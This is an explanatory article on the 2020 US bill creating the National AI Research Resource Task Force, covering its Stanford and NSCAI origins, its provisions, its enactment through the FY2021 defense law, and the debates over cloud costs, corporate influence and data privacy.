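# The National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020 (H.R. 7096 / S. 3890)

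## Why universities, companies and a national security commission wanted a shared AI research resource

The National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020 was a bipartisan bill in the United States Congress to create a task force of twelve experts. The Task Force would plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared national system of computing power, data and training for AI researchers. Neither chamber voted on the bill separately, but Congress enacted its text as section 5106 of the National AI Initiative Act, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021.

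### Some terms

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most AI systems in 2020 relied on deep learning, which William Crumpler explains in *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, a post for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A deep learning system passes data through layers of artificial neurons, and each neuron does a small calculation. To train the system, engineers run thousands or millions of examples through the layers until it picks out the right patterns. More layers and more examples require more calculations, and so more chips running for longer. A research group can buy those chips or rent time on them from a cloud provider, a company that leases out the computers in its data centers.

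The House and the Senate must both pass the same text for a bill to become law, so sponsors often introduce matching texts, called companion bills, in the two chambers. On 4 June 2020, Representatives Anna Eshoo (Democrat, California), Anthony Gonzalez (Republican, Ohio) and Mikie Sherrill (Democrat, New Jersey) introduced H.R. 7096, and Senators Rob Portman (Republican, Ohio) and Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) introduced S. 3890. MeriTalk and other outlets called the Senate bill the National Cloud Computing Task Force Act, but both bills are officially titled the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*.

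An authorization permits or directs a program, and an appropriation pays for it. Congress can authorize a program without funding it. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy. Because Congress passes one every year, members often attach unrelated bills to it.

### Stanford's campaign

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University were among the first to call for such a system, according to Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource*. Etchemendy, a former provost, and Li, a computer scientist, were co-directors of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In October 2019, in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI*, they asked the federal government to invest at least $120 billion in AI over ten years. Each year, $7 billion would go to public research, $3 billion to education and $2 billion to entrepreneurs.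 They devoted one sentence to a "National Research Cloud" that would supply data and computing power to researchers working in the public interest. Training AI takes so much of both, they wrote, that giant corporations have a major advantage.

Five months later, in a statement of 28 March 2020, Etchemendy and Li made the cloud their whole proposal. The statement, Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), names two shortages that held university researchers back, of compute and of large data sets. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of compute to train Meena, a chatbot it announced earlier that year, and Etchemendy and Li wrote that most corporations could not afford that for a single project, let alone academics. Companies and government controlled most of the large data sets, and government could open its own. With privacy protections, records from Medicare and the Veterans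 Administration might help researchers improve care and lower its cost, and federal weather data might help them forecast crop yields. Li's slides, *The Need for a National Research Cloud for Human-Centered AI Research*, add a third shortage, of staff who know how to use the hardware.

HAI had also organized a joint letter to President Trump and Congress, which the presidents and provosts of 22 universities signed. VentureBeat reported in June 2020 that the universities had sent it the year before, and Crumpler wrote that they had submitted it, but Etchemendy and Li wrote in March that they had decided to hold it back while university leaders dealt with the pandemic. Some version did reach reporters, because ExecutiveGov's *Stanford University Asks Govt to Create Joint Research Cloud* quotes from it. The signatories wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to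 set up a bipartisan task force to work out what compute and data academics needed and write a plan "that ramps up over the next five years". They left most of the design to policymakers, but suggested as models the facilities that the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already ran, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Stanford Proposes Creation of National AI Research Cloud*.

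In Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021), Beth Jensen counts 22 of the country's top 30 computer science universities as backers of the initiative, and lists "the Stanfords" alongside Google and Microsoft among those that can afford advanced AI. Researchers elsewhere were worse off. For someone at a college in a state like Kansas, Etchemendy said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, "there's no way for you to do this research now". The campaign therefore covered two different needs, since leading departments wanted to run experiments on something like Google's scale and small colleges wanted to run any at all. A fixed amount of compute would support many more of the small colleges' experiments.

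### The commission's diagnosis and its request

The other push came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created through the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, published in March 2020, treated research funding and research infrastructure as separate problems.

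The commissioners based their case for more funding on figures from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much university research. In 2017 NSF funded $122 million of core AI research and left $174 million of highly rated proposals unfunded. In 2018 it funded $165 million and left $185 million of highly rated proposals unfunded. By value, NSF funded a little under half of the work that reviewers rated highly. The White House had asked for more AI money in its 2021 budget but also for a 6 percent cut to NSF overall. The commissioners wanted Congress to add about $1 billion, including $450 million for NSF, which would roughly double non-defense AI research funding to $2 billion.

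These figures show a shortage of grants. A shared computing system would have helped the rejected applicants only with the part of their budgets that went to computing, and the commissioners did not estimate that share.

The NSCAI based its case for the NAIRR on a divide between the "haves" in the private sector and the "have nots" in academia. It wrote that the compute to build a leading-edge model could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, much less than the Meena figure but still too much for most academics. Open data was scarce, which pushed students and professors toward existing data sets, and few institutions had people who could use the tools well. The NSCAI concluded that the country's research was shifting toward "applied, market-driven endeavors" and that universities would get worse at training the next generation. An executive order of February 2019 had already directed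 federal agencies to open up their data and computing resources to AI researchers. Agencies that tried to share data had run into problems with quality, privacy and intellectual property.

The commissioners proposed a remedy in Recommendation 3 and attached draft legal text. Congress would authorize a task force led jointly by NSF and OSTP, with members from government, universities and companies. Within 180 days of enactment, the members would deliver a roadmap in which they decided which agency should own the resource, who should govern it, what it should be able to do, and how to sustain it at minimal cost to the researcher. The agency they chose would then run a five-year pilot, for which the commissioners wanted Congress to authorize and appropriate $25 million in the first year to cover staff, data storage and compute. Partnerships with companies would make the money go further and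 save the government the start-up costs of its own data center. The task force would decide whether to build a single cloud or link several together.

The pilot's first-year budget of $25 million was modest even then. At Meena's price, it would have paid for about sixteen training runs, with nothing left for staff or storage. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li later estimated that a full research cloud would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years, 40 to 400 times the pilot's first-year budget. The bill that followed in June 2020 kept the task force but omitted the pilot.

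### Sponsors and endorsers

In Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research*, Portman gave "China and their advancements" as one reason for the bill. He also said that his work with the Senate AI Caucus, which he had founded with Heinrich, had made him worry about a gap in American leadership, and that constituents had told him how much researchers needed the resource. He added that Japan was already building a national cloud. He made a fairness argument to the New York Times, saying "you shouldn't have to work at Google to have access to this technology", in a story of 30 June 2020 reproduced in the blog post *National Research Cloud Coming*.

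Inside Tech Media's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020) quotes Eshoo describing the aim as "pooling data, compute power, and educational resources", which she said would keep the country's global lead. When the senators introduced their bill, MeriTalk reported Heinrich's warning that "important ethical, safety, and privacy principles will be at risk" if the United States left the development of AI to other nations.

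On 30 June, the day before the House Armed Services Committee took up that year's NDAA, more than 20 companies, universities and other organizations endorsed the bill, including Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA. MeriTalk lists nine universities: Stanford, Ohio State, Princeton, UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Penn State, the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins. Yuan (2020), in *Top US AI Research Institutes and Tech Companies Support National AI Research*, also lists OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI and the engineers' association IEEE, and VentureBeat adds Mozilla. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, said that the NAIRR would give academics "the cloud computing resources necessary for experiments at scale". Google, Amazon and Microsoft sold such resources, and the Times pointed out that the scientists would become "government-subsidized customers of the tech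 giants".

### The evidence in 2020

Supporters tended to combine arguments about fair access for academics, the loss of talent to industry and competition with China, sometimes in a single sentence. These arguments are separate, and the evidence for them was uneven.

The argument about access had the most evidence behind it. Crumpler's CSIS post reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a total increase of about 300,000 times. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how many transistors fit on a chip, the increase would have been about sevenfold. Even if cloud prices were falling, demand for compute was rising far faster. Crumpler also pointed to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit but in 2019 opened a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, having concluded that it could not otherwise compete with companies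 like Google. A university department was very unlikely to be able to compete on its own either.

All of this describes the biggest projects of the richest laboratories, so it is good evidence that academics could not copy those projects but much weaker evidence about what they needed for their own. Neither the Stanford statement nor the NSCAI's discussion of infrastructure gives the number of academic projects that failed for lack of compute, or estimates how much would have been enough. Crumpler acknowledged that researchers were still arguing over how long such compute-hungry methods would stay dominant. The dollar figures are from 2020, but supporters of a later bill to make the NAIRR permanent say that a few large technology companies still dominate AI research infrastructure, as ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reported in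 2026.

The worry about talent was that professors and graduate students were leaving for companies and that too few people would remain to teach. In its interim report of November 2019, covered in Nextgov's *Government Needs Investment, Cooperation on AI* (2019), the NSCAI warned that this brain drain "damages our ability to train the next generation". It mainly cited the fact that federal research funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 percent over five years while tenure-track positions had grown by 118 percent. One of its two sources for this comparison is an analysis of advertised faculty searches, so the larger figure probably counts jobs that departments were trying to fill rather than professors in post. Departments were under strain either way, but the figures don't measure how many people left or why. The commissioners wrote of an "accelerating rate" of departures without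 giving the rate.

The Times named access to the companies' data centers and "lucrative pay packages" as the attractions of industry. A shared resource could compete only with the data centers. The supply of new researchers was also increasing, and according to Li's slides, growth in AI doctorates rose from an average of 4 percent between 2010 and 2017 to 22 percent in 2018. The history of deep learning supports the talent argument better. A small group of academics had kept the field going since the 1980s, when it offered little prospect of profit, and it took off only after 2012, once there was enough data and computing power. If researchers like them all move to companies that focus on products, there may be nobody left to develop the next idea of this kind.

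Portman's first reason for the bill was China, but the evidence on China was the least directly related to it. CDRinfo carried Schmidt's remarks on the interim report, in which he said that China led in face-recognition surveillance and financial technology, but that this did not put it ahead in AI overall. The United States had a clear advantage in talent. Fortune (2019) cited a report from the Stanford-New America DigiChina Project that called the United States a "massive net importer" of AI talent, and an estimate that nearly three-quarters of Chinese AI researchers went overseas after training. Crumpler wrote that concern about computing power was a major reason for the Chinese government's new focus on AI chips and high-performance computing.

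To connect competition with China to professors' access to computing, supporters had to assume that the American lead rests on basic research in universities, so that whatever deprives universities of resources helps China. As examples, Etchemendy and Li traced the laser, the Internet, GPS and AI itself to federally funded research. This is plausible, though they did not try to measure how much of the lead depended on university research. The assumption also gave supporters a reason to attach a bill about university computing to a defense law.

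## What the bill said and how it became law

Apart from a section giving its title, the bill had one section, which directed the head of NSF, in coordination with the head of OSTP, to set up the Task Force. Its members would investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. H.R. 7096 authorized no money for the Task Force or the resource, and it gave no agency permission to build anything. After the Task Force reported, either Congress would have to pass another law or an agency would have to start the resource with its existing powers and money.

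### The provisions

The bill defines the resource as a system that gives researchers and students access to compute, data sets, educational tools and user support. The data sets must be "co-located" with the compute, meaning stored on the same system, so that researchers don't have to move huge files. The data can come from government or elsewhere but must be "publicly available". Read literally, this excludes two of Etchemendy and Li's examples, because individual Medicare and Veterans Administration records are confidential. An agency would first have to release a version without identifying details.

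The definition covers people "across scientific fields and disciplines" and does not mention their employers. The Task Force would therefore have to decide whether company scientists could use the resource, and who would get priority when demand exceeded supply. Later bills to make the NAIRR permanent reuse this definition.

The bill uses "ownership" to mean responsibility and accountability for implementing, deploying and developing the resource, and for staffing that work. An agency could own the NAIRR in this sense while renting every processor from a cloud provider.

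The Task Force would have twelve members, four each from the federal government, universities and private organizations. The directors of OSTP and NSF, or people they designated, would hold two of the federal seats as co-chairs and choose the other ten members. Every member would have to be a technical expert in AI or a related subject, which would make it harder to seat, for instance, a privacy lawyer. The private seats would be open to nonprofits as well as companies, since both are private organizations.

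The roadmap had to contain nine parts:

1. goals for the resource and ways to measure its success
2. a plan for ownership and administration, with a responsible agency or organization and a governance structure
3. a model for governance and oversight, covering strategy, program decisions and the allocation of resources
4. the capabilities that a shared computing system would need, such as room to grow, secure access, staff to prepare the data, and a user portal
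5. the barriers to sharing high-quality government data, with solutions
6. security requirements and a framework for controlling access
7. privacy and civil liberties requirements
8. a plan for sustaining the resource, including through federal funding and private partnerships
9. the parameters for setting it up, including agencies' roles and a series of milestones

The list includes governance twice but omits the question of whether to build the resource. The Task Force would have had to give Congress a plan for a NAIRR even if it had concluded against one, so the sponsors evidently expected it to support building one. None of the nine parts expressly calls for an estimate of how much compute researchers needed.

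While working on the roadmap, the members would have to consult NSF and OSTP (whose directors led the Task Force), the National Academies, NIST, the Departments of Energy and Defense, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. They would also have to consult industry, universities, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its intelligence counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). They did not have to follow anyone's advice. Federal agencies would lend them staff, and the co-chairs could hire from outside government, although the bill provided no money for salaries.

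The co-chairs had 120 days from enactment to appoint the members. An interim report was due six months after the last appointment and a final report three months after that. The Task Force would dissolve 90 days later and transfer its records to the National Archives. If everyone met the deadlines, Congress would have the roadmap about thirteen months after enactment. Late appointments would push back all the later deadlines.

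### What the sponsors changed in the commission's draft

Much of this wording matches the draft legal text in an appendix to the NSCAI's March report. The two definitions of the resource are nearly the same, but the commission wrote "cloud-based system" where the bill has only "system". The word "cloud" appears nowhere in the bill, so the task force could have recommended supercomputers at national laboratories instead. Some outlets called the Senate bill the National Cloud Computing Task Force Act, but that name was unofficial and, given the bill's wording, misleading.

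The sponsors' largest change was to replace the pilot with the question of whether a resource was advisable. Under the commission's draft, the pilot would have followed the study automatically, with "sufficient" funding for staff and support. A study alone was probably easier to pass, since nobody had to vote for a new program, but supporters would have to persuade Congress again before anyone could count on a permanent resource.

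The commissioners had also wanted a faster study. Their draft gave NSF and OSTP 30 days to set up the task force and called for a roadmap within 180 days, less than half the time the bill allowed.

The commission's list of possible capabilities included "computation on hosted data that does not leave the platform", which means researchers send their programs to the data and take away only the results. The pilot would also have tested ways to anonymize data. The bill contains neither measure, but unlike the commission's draft, it requires an assessment of privacy and civil liberties to work out what safeguards the resource would need.

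The bill also omitted other parts of the commission's proposal, which left the Task Force with more to settle. The commission wanted minimal cost to researchers, but the bill has no provision on price. The commission also wanted seats for agencies with AI expertise or data sets to contribute. The bill reserved none for agencies that held data, even though the roadmap had to address the barriers to releasing it.

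### The route through the defense bill

BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists nine House sponsors: Eshoo, Gonzalez, Sherrill, Anthony Brindisi, Ro Khanna, Brenda Lawrence, Jerry McNerney, Seth Moulton and Adam Schiff. Gonzalez was the only Republican among them.

The House bill went to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee and the Senate bill to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. Neither committee acted on its bill. S. 3890 has no recorded actions after 4 June 2020, the day it was introduced, and H.R. 7096 died in committee.

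The leaders of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson (Democrat, Texas) and Frank Lucas (Republican, Oklahoma), had already introduced a larger AI bill in March. H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, would coordinate federal AI research through a White House office and a committee of agencies, fund research institutes, and have NIST develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020* puts the bill's cost at nearly $6.5 billion over five years.

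H.R. 6216 called for a study rather than a task force. Its findings stated that academics, federal laboratories and much of the private sector had limited access to good data and computing. Section 106 assigned the study to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO would have a year to survey government-supported civilian computing at universities and federal laboratories, evaluate what the public and private sectors would need for AI over the next five years, and recommend ways to meet that need. As a separate measure, this bill also died in committee.

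Kendra Horn, a Democrat from Oklahoma, combined the two bills. She sat on both the Science Committee and the Armed Services Committee, which writes the House version of the NDAA. When the Armed Services Committee met on 1 July 2020 to amend that year's NDAA, Horn offered an amendment that added most of H.R. 6216 as a new division, with the Task Force as section 5107, directly after the GAO study. Four of the nine House sponsors, Brindisi, Khanna, Moulton and Sherrill, offered their own amendments at the same meeting.

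The House Armed Services Committee (2020) considered Horn's amendment in a package with dozens of others, on unrelated subjects such as plague vaccines and high-powered microwave weapons. The committee's list describes the amendment in one line, "Establishes a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative", and doesn't mention a task force. Two other amendments in the package contained recommendations attributed to the NSCAI, but the list's descriptions of them don't mention the Task Force either. The drafters seem to have combined the bills in a hurry. Many cross-references in the amendment were still in brackets, and the Task Force section cited the GAO study as "Section 106 of this Act", its old number in H.R. 6216. The next section urged the government to prevent several kinds of harmful AI, including artificial general intelligence systems "that may become self-aware or uncontrollable".

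The committee approved the defense bill unanimously, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Adds NDAA Amendments Based On Recommendations From AI, Cyber Commissions*. The full House passed it on 21 July. The Congressional Record (2020) for that debate includes another amendment, in which Horn proposed authorizing $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, but the Task Force section never authorized a specific amount.

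The two chambers then appointed conferees to negotiate a single text from the House and Senate versions. Horn, one of the conferees, argued in an op-ed for The Hill that the country needed the defense bill partly because of "our lagging national investment in AI". The House passed the negotiated text in December. In the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020), the two leaders called the AI initiative one of the year's "signature achievements" and thanked the Senate Commerce Committee, where S. 3890 had stalled. Neither this statement nor the House Science Committee's July statement, *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020), mentions the Task Force.

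President Trump vetoed the defense bill on 23 December for reasons unrelated to AI research, mainly that it required the military to rename bases that honored Confederate officers and that it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto on 28 December. The Senate followed on 1 January 2021 by 81 votes to 13, according to LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*, and the provision creating the Task Force became law that day.

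This was a common route for AI legislation at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* counts at least four laws from that Congress with AI provisions. Another was the year's large spending law, which included a separate bill on the government's own use of AI. Supporters of a small research bill benefited greatly from attaching it to a law that Congress was determined to pass, but the bill received less scrutiny as a result. Neither committee that received the bill reported it, and members who voted for the defense law were also voting on thousands of other provisions.

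### From the bill to section 5106

Most of section 5106 repeats the bill word for word, including one mistaken reference to the "National Sciences Foundation", which the editors of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* corrected in a footnote. Congress also made several substantive changes, some by 1 July and the rest between then and final passage.

| Provision | The bill, 4 June 2020 | Horn's amendment, 1 July 2020 | Section 5106, 1 January 2021 |
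|---|---|---|---|
| Four federal seats | Any part of the federal government | Members of the new Interagency Committee | Members of the Interagency Committee |
| Interim report | 6 months after the last appointment | 12 months | 12 months |
| Final report | 3 months after the interim report | 6 months | 6 months |
| GAO computing study | None | Final report must take it into account | No mention |
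| Rights review | Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy and civil liberties | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Consultation list | Includes DARPA and IARPA | Includes DARPA and IARPA | Drops both; adds the Director of National Intelligence, three departments, and civil and disability rights groups |
| Outside staff | Co-chairs may hire | Co-chairs may hire | No power to hire |
| Pay for non-federal members | No provision | No provision | Prohibited |

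The new deadlines doubled the time allowed for the reports. If the co-chairs filled every seat by the 1 May 2021 deadline, the roadmap would be due around the start of November 2022, some 22 months after enactment. Under the commission's schedule, it would have been due by the end of June 2021.

The GAO study may explain the extra time. GAO had a year to finish it, and the bill's original schedule would have left the Task Force only about a month to use the results. The enacted section does not mention the study but keeps the longer deadlines. Omitting the study was a loss, because the case for the NAIRR in 2020 lacked a good estimate of how much compute researchers needed, and GAO would have had to examine the question. Section 5106 allowed the Task Force to make its own estimate but did not require one.

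Moving the federal seats to the Interagency Committee changed less, because most of the likely candidates still qualified. Horn's amendment gave that committee representatives from eighteen named agencies and offices and let the head of OSTP add more.

The changes to the consultation list are also smaller than they look. DARPA is part of the Defense Department, which stayed on the list, and IARPA is part of the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who was added. The three new departments were Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Health and Human Services runs Medicare, so the Task Force would now have to consult the department that held some of the data Stanford wanted. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which held the other health records in Stanford's example, was on neither version of the list.

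Adding civil rights to the required review widened it beyond civil liberties, which mostly concern what the government may do to people, such as searching their records. Civil rights concern equal treatment, so the review would also cover the possibility that researchers would use the resource to build systems that work worse for some groups than for others. Civil and disability rights organizations also gained a right to be consulted, but no guaranteed seat on the task force. The co-chairs could give one of them a seat for private organizations only if it had a technical expert to send.

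The last two changes affected who could do the work. The co-chairs could not hire staff, so they had to rely on employees whom other agencies agreed to lend. The eight members from universities and private organizations would receive travel expenses but no pay. A large company or research university can easily keep paying an employee who spends part of eighteen months on a federal plan, but this is much harder for a small college or advocacy group.

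## Objections to the plan and the supporters' replies

The sharpest public criticism of the plan came after the bill had become law, and it also focused mainly on company influence. The Task Force had asked for public comments, and on 1 October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study how technology affects society, urged it to recommend against any shared computing resource.

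### Who would gain

The institutes argued that for years to come, only the big technology companies could supply computing on the scale the plan required. A program meant to "democratize" AI research would therefore pay the companies that already dominated it and "expand and entrench" their power. Cloud providers also supply the software in which researchers build and test their models, so academics who moved to a national cloud would come to depend on the companies' tools too. The institutes expected all this to make the companies harder to regulate.

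They also called the NSCAI "a very conflicted body". Four of its fifteen commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing: Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Stanford had similar ties. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a blueprint for a National Research Cloud published in October 2021, discloses that Stanford had lobbied for the bill and that its institute HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. HAI had commissioned the blueprint from a team in Stanford Law School's Policy Lab program. These ties are a good reason to check the supporters' arguments, but they don't show that anyone distorted those arguments. The blueprint's cost figures favored building over renting, which was against the donors' interests.

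The supporters relied mainly on the NSCAI's practical argument that using companies' existing capacity would save the government the start-up costs of its own data center. The Stanford team added that the government would still depend on the industry if it built a public data center, because it would have to buy chips from a handful of suppliers and probably hire a large technology company to build the system.

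That is true of the machines the government already owned, such as Summit, a supercomputer that IBM built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. But Summit also shows that the institutes went too far in saying there was "no scenario" in which public bodies could run such a resource separately from the big platforms. A government that owns its machines pays a supplier every few years and decides who uses them and how, while one that rents has to keep paying and accept the provider's changes to its products.

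In his CSIS post, Crumpler argued, by contrast, that a small number of companies would control the field if universities could not afford to do AI research. Both sides could be right, since a national cloud could make professors less dependent on industry jobs while making the cloud companies richer. The Stanford team conceded that the resource would not stop power from concentrating in the industry and was not "a tool of antitrust".

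The institutes also questioned whether the money should go to compute. They said that lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups also do important work on AI, and that few of them need a supercomputer. They suggested spending the money on scholarships for underrepresented students, on placing social scientists in federal agencies, and on public forums for the communities that AI harms most. They also warned that large models reproduce social biases and use a great deal of energy. The Stanford team cited an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, emitted the equivalent of 552 tons of carbon dioxide, about 35 times what an average American emits in a year.

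The Stanford team answered that academics needed compute and data to check large models for bias and privacy violations. This is a good argument for giving compute to people who audit models, but it does little for a historian or a tenants' group, and the bill had no money for them.

### Renting or building

Etchemendy firmly favored renting cloud computing. He told Science magazine in January 2021 that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because "it would be obsolete within a few years", while cloud companies spent heavily to keep their equipment current. Renting would also be quicker, since the Stanford team estimated that a new government system would take about two years to build once a contractor was chosen. Many researchers also already knew the commercial software.

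Jeannette Wing, a Columbia University computer scientist who had led NSF's computing directorate, wanted universities to use the cloud for all their research. But she told Science that the services were hard for non-technical people to use and that prices were "out of line for academics".

The blueprint compared the cost of owning a supercomputer with the cost of renting commercial cloud computing. The Stanford team used Summit, which has 27,648 NVIDIA chips, as its example of a system the government could own. The Department of Energy's 2014 request for bids set a maximum of $155 million for building it, and engineering, five years of maintenance and interest brought the total to about $192 million. The team then priced the same number of the same chips on Amazon Web Services for five years. It extended Amazon's three-year rates and subtracted 10 percent, a discount that one major university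 had negotiated.

If researchers used every chip around the clock, renting would cost 7.5 times as much as Summit, or about $1.4 billion. Amazon would have to take 88 percent off its standard rates to match the cost of owning. In a second scenario, demand peaked for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and could fall to zero at other times. Renting would still cost 2.8 times as much, or about $540 million. Earlier comparisons that the team collected point the same way:

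| Publicly owned system | Commercial alternative | Cost of renting as a multiple of owning |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, constant use | Amazon, five years | 7.5 |
| Summit, fluctuating use | Amazon, five years | 2.8 |
| Purdue University cluster | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, five years | 2.7, 3.2 and 5.5 |
| Indiana University, Big Red II | Amazon, three years | 2.5 |
| Virginia Tech clusters | Amazon, five years | 8.8 |
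| Compute Canada | Commercial clouds | 4 to 10 |

The gap exists partly because commercial clouds are designed for customers who need a machine to be available at any moment. Compute Canada, which runs shared systems for Canadian academics, got more computing for its money by accepting lower availability.

The comparison with Summit probably makes owning look too cheap. Amazon's prices include buildings, electricity and staff, and the $192 million appears to leave most of these out. The Stanford team acknowledged that it might have missed some such costs, and reported that Oak Ridge's computing facility had requested $225 million in 2021 to operate all its systems. If Summit accounted for half of that every year, owning it for five years would cost about $750 million. That is about half the price of renting under constant use, but more than the price of renting under fluctuating use. Other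 omissions make renting look too cheap. The team left out storage, for which Compute Canada found commercial prices 40 times its own costs, and the extra that providers charge to meet government security rules.

The answer therefore depends largely on how busy the machines would be. Researchers' demand for Compute Canada's machines already exceeded the supply, so a national system with a queue would probably be busy most of the time. Etchemendy's point about obsolescence is weaker than it sounds, because Energy Department supercomputers usually lasted about seven years, and Summit, completed in 2018, was still the second fastest in the world in 2020.

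The Stanford team recommended that the government start by paying for commercial cloud time through an expanded version of CloudBank, an NSF program that buys it for researchers at a discount. Every professor eligible to lead research projects would get a basic allowance and could apply for more. Meanwhile, the government would test a publicly owned system, partly to find out whether it could make one as easy to use as the commercial services. Dakota Cary also favored CloudBank in *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, a comment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

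Renting has since become less attractive in one respect. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) reports that paying for cloud time as needed no longer works well when many customers compete for the same machines, and that small research groups can't afford to reserve them. A national program could reserve machines for these groups. The same paper warns that research centers may be unable to buy systems as large as they need, so building would not necessarily avoid the shortage.

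### Government records

Supporters wanted researchers to have privacy-protected access to government data, including Medicare and Veterans Administration health records. AI Now and Data & Society replied that even anonymized data sets could put people's privacy at risk, and that methods for protecting them worked much better in theory than in practice. They also feared that a company could take a model that academics had trained on public records and use it for something else, and that corporate secrecy might keep anyone from finding out. They wanted the government to pause the whole project until it had solved these problems.

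The Washington Times (2020) also warned that a central research hub would attract foreign spies, noting that the National Institutes of Health had identified 399 "scientists of possible concern" over undisclosed foreign ties. That figure concerns what scientists told their funder, so it provides little evidence about whether a shared computing system would be less secure than hundreds of separate university systems.

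The Privacy Act of 1974 already restricted the matching of records about individuals between agencies. It also generally bars an agency from disclosing a person's records without consent, but allows release for statistical research if the records don't identify anyone. Some researchers already had access to sensitive data under such rules, and the agency that runs Medicare let them work remotely on approved files. The dispute was therefore mostly about how many more people should get access, to which records, and under what controls.

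The Stanford blueprint relied mainly on controlling access to data. Researchers would automatically get data that was already public, and would have to apply project by project for anything more sensitive. Applicants for restricted data would also have to write a statement on the ethical impact of their project. Researchers would work on the most sensitive records in a virtual "data safe room", a monitored online environment. The California Policy Lab, a University of California institute, already used a version that blocked all outgoing connections so researchers could not send the data elsewhere.

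Technical methods would add a second layer of protection. One of them, differential privacy, adds random noise to data or results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. The team recommended starting with low-risk data, such as satellite images and weather records, and leaving tax and veterans' records until later.

These protections are sensible, but they leave several problems unsolved. Noise makes results less accurate and can hide errors that affect small groups, which are the errors someone checking a model for bias needs to find. Combining two anonymous data sets can reveal who is in them. A trained model can also leak information about the records used to train it, even if the records never leave the safe room. And once a researcher has published a model, rules about access to the data do little to control how others use the model.

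The Stanford team thought that much AI research would qualify for the statistical exception, but admitted that the meaning of "statistical purpose" was unclear. It advised against making the resource a federal agency, partly to avoid the limits on matching records. The team said that nobody should use the resource for "an end run around the Privacy Act", but Congress had imposed the matching limits to prevent the government from building a central file on each citizen. Combining many agencies' records outside government could recreate some of that danger.

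Agencies might also refuse to take part. The blueprint cites a survey in which about half of agencies said a lack of money or suitable staff was their biggest barrier to sharing data. The plan to start with weather and satellite data avoids most of these difficulties, but it postpones the medical research that supporters had used to promote the idea.

### Planning or starting at once

The bill provided only for a plan and left out the NSCAI's pilot, which the commissioners had called a "proving ground" for anonymization techniques, data standards and rules on which data to release. Such questions are hard to settle in a written plan. But a pilot would have required the government to choose an agency and a supplier early, and both choices could have been hard to reverse once researchers depended on them.

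The Trump administration proposed a third approach on 17 November 2020, about six weeks before the defense bill became law. The National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020) recommended that agencies run their own pilots on commercial clouds and share what they learned. Seven agencies and departments had already begun. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was putting its weather and climate data on commercial clouds, and the Department of Veterans Affairs was working out how to store its data securely and what it would cost to support thousands of studies. Officials would then track usage, costs and results to judge whether a National Research Cloud was viable. Other groups would work on training, a common login, and ways to move software between providers.

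This approach needed no new law, and it could produce evidence about demand for computing, which the case for the NAIRR lacked. CloudBank opened in September 2020 with a five-year budget of $5 million. According to Science, only 150 NSF grantees asked for cloud computing money in 2019, though the number of requests had doubled in five years. Of the 150, 67 had grants from the computing directorate, which made more than 2,000 awards that year. Researchers may not have needed the cloud, or they may not have known how to use it. A pilot that offered both computing and advice could help show which.

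The report covered only commercial clouds, so the agency pilots could not show whether the government would do better to build its own system. Most of the pilots also handled only one agency's data or served only its researchers, so they were a poor test of combining records from several agencies or dividing scarce computing among researchers nationwide.

The bill settled only the timing, by putting a national plan first, and it still let agencies continue their pilots. It left the Task Force to decide whether to rent or build computing capacity, how much to rely on companies, and how to turn the required privacy review into rules. AI Now and Data & Society could still hope to influence those choices. Their main request was harder to grant because the law required a roadmap either way.

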